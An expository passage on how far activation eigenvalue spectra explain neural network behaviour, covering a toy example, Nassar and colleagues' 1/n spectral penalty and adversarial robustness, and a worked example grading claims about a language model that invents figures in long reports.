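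We now shrink the activations to a quarter of their length along one direction and leave the readout unchanged. This reduces one eigenvalue from 4 to 0.25 and the participation ratio from 2 to 1.12, whichever direction we choose. But the effect on the task depends on the direction.

| Direction we shrink | Colour accuracy | Shape accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 69% | 98% | 83% |
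| Second unit | 98% | 69% | 83% |
| Diagonal (1, 1) | 83% | 83% | 83% |

In the last row, the red circle moves from (2, 2) to (0.5, 0.5), but the red square stays at (2, −2) because it lies at right angles to the diagonal. The same is true of the blue images, so accuracy falls for half the images and stays the same for the others.

A claim that the smaller eigenvalue harms colour recognition is therefore ambiguous. The average accuracy over both tasks varies much less, staying between 83 and 84 per cent whichever direction we shrink. In this example, the spectrum is nearly sufficient to explain average performance if the readout stays fixed. But training would usually change the readout too. If we shrink the first unit and multiply its readout weight by 4 before the noise enters, both accuracies stay at 97.7 per cent, although the spectrum is still (4, 0.25).

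### Training networks towards a 1/n spectrum

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, intervened on the spectrum directly. The mouse recordings had appeared a year earlier, and they wanted to know whether a 1/n spectrum would make an artificial network harder to fool. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and added a penalty that pushed the eigenvalues from rank 10 onwards towards a 1/n law. For a layer of N units, the penalty was

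(β/N) Σ [(rₙ − 1)² + max(0, rₙ − 1)]

where rₙ is the nth eigenvalue divided by its target, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The target for rank n is 10λ₁₀/n, so it always matches the tenth eigenvalue. For example, if the tenth eigenvalue is 0.5, the target for the twentieth is 0.25. A twentieth eigenvalue of 0.05 gives r = 0.2 and adds 0.64 to the sum, while one of 0.45 gives r = 1.8 and adds 0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44. The second term penalises slow decay more heavily because the theory associates slow decay with a code that is not smooth.

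They then altered the test images to cause errors, changing each pixel by no more than a set amount. One attack made the change in a single step, and a stronger one used 40 smaller steps. The penalty made a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units significantly more resistant to both attacks, although the network had never trained on altered images. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the network was far less resistant than the best defences. The main results use the best of three penalty strengths, which may make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is.

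The results were less clear for deeper networks. The table shows results for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. One comparison used a Jacobian penalty, which penalizes rapid changes in the network's error as the image changes.

| Change during training | Last hidden layer | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n penalty on the last layer only | near 1/n | no better than an ordinary network |
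| Second layer whitened | no 1/n penalty | worse than an ordinary network |
| Second layer whitened, 1/n penalty on the last | 1/n tail | no better than whitening alone |
| 1/n penalty on every layer | near 1/n | better than an ordinary network |
| Jacobian penalty | not 1/n | better than the 1/n penalty on every layer |

Three of these networks had last-layer spectra close to 1/n but differed in resistance, so the last layer's spectrum does not explain resistance even in this small set. The spectra of all the layers together might explain it better, though the penalty moved the earlier layers' spectra only part of the way to 1/n. In a convolutional network, a penalty on the last layer was enough to improve resistance, and extending it to every layer added little.

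The Jacobian results show that a network can resist these attacks without a 1/n spectrum. The ranking of the two penalties also depended on the kind of disturbance. When Nassar and colleagues added random noise to the images instead, their convolutional networks with the spectral penalty outperformed those with the Jacobian penalty, so a claim about robustness needs to specify which disturbances it covers.

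The penalty changed more than the spectrum. Nassar and colleagues mapped how strongly each eigenvalue of the last layer depended on each pixel. The patterns in these maps were smoother and covered more of the image in both the fully connected network with the penalty on every layer and the Jacobian-penalised network. These smoother features could explain the resistance, with the 1/n spectrum as a side effect, or the spectrum might matter because it encourages such features. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

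Adding hidden units that the output does not use, as in the earlier two-unit layer, would change the spectrum without affecting resistance. Nassar and colleagues' experiment is therefore evidence that training with their penalty can increase resistance, which is a narrower claim than saying that a 1/n spectrum increases it.

The later experiments by Gerum and colleagues also make the broader claim harder to defend. Nassar and colleagues tested only one target exponent, 1, whereas Gerum and colleagues' networks were more resistant at higher exponents. The two studies used different networks and penalties, so neither directly refutes the other. A more informative experiment would use several methods to give networks the same spectrum and check whether they become equally resistant.

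### One claim at four strengths

Suppose a language model summarises short company reports accurately but invents figures when the reports are long. An analyst finds that one layer's activations have a lower effective rank for the long reports and concludes that the model fails "because its activations collapse". That conclusion could mean any of the four claims in the table, and each needs different evidence.

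| Strength | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The layer's effective rank averages 120 on long reports and 300 on short ones. | The same number of tokens and the same sampling rule for both groups, and a repeat on other reports |
| Prediction | Among new reports of equal length, a lower effective rank goes with more invented figures. | Tests on new reports with checked figures, and better predictions than simpler signals give |
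| General explanation | In transformers trained in the usual way, reducing this layer's effective rank to about 120 causes more invented figures, whichever directions lose variance. | Similar effects in several models and from several ways of reducing the rank, and fewer invented figures when the rank returns to normal |
| Mechanism | On long reports, certain attention heads stop copying figures from the source, and later layers fill the gap with plausible numbers. | Interventions on those heads that both cause and repair the failure, and a search for other components that contribute |

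Even the description can mislead if the two groups differ in more than length. If the short reports come from many industries and the long ones all come from banks, the layer's activations may vary less on the long reports because their subject matter is narrower. The analyst could check this by comparing full reports with shortened versions of the same reports.

To test the general explanation, the analyst could shrink the layer's activity along directions that carry figures, and separately along other directions, changing the eigenvalues in the same way each time. If only the first intervention causes invented figures, the explanation should cite the figure-carrying directions instead of effective rank. If both have similar effects in several models, the case for a general explanation becomes much stronger, even if the models use different circuits.

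To test the mechanism, the analyst could record the heads' output on a shortened report and insert it while the model processes the full version, which should restore the correct figure. Blocking the same heads on short reports should make the model invent figures there too. These results would show that the heads matter, but not that they are the whole mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. Researchers also tend to choose their targets with methods such as principal component analysis, so they may never test a component that carries little variance.

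The mechanism could be correct even if the general explanation is false. If the heads stop copying figures, the layer receives less varied information, so its effective rank may fall. Adding random variation to the layer would then restore the effective rank without restoring the figures.
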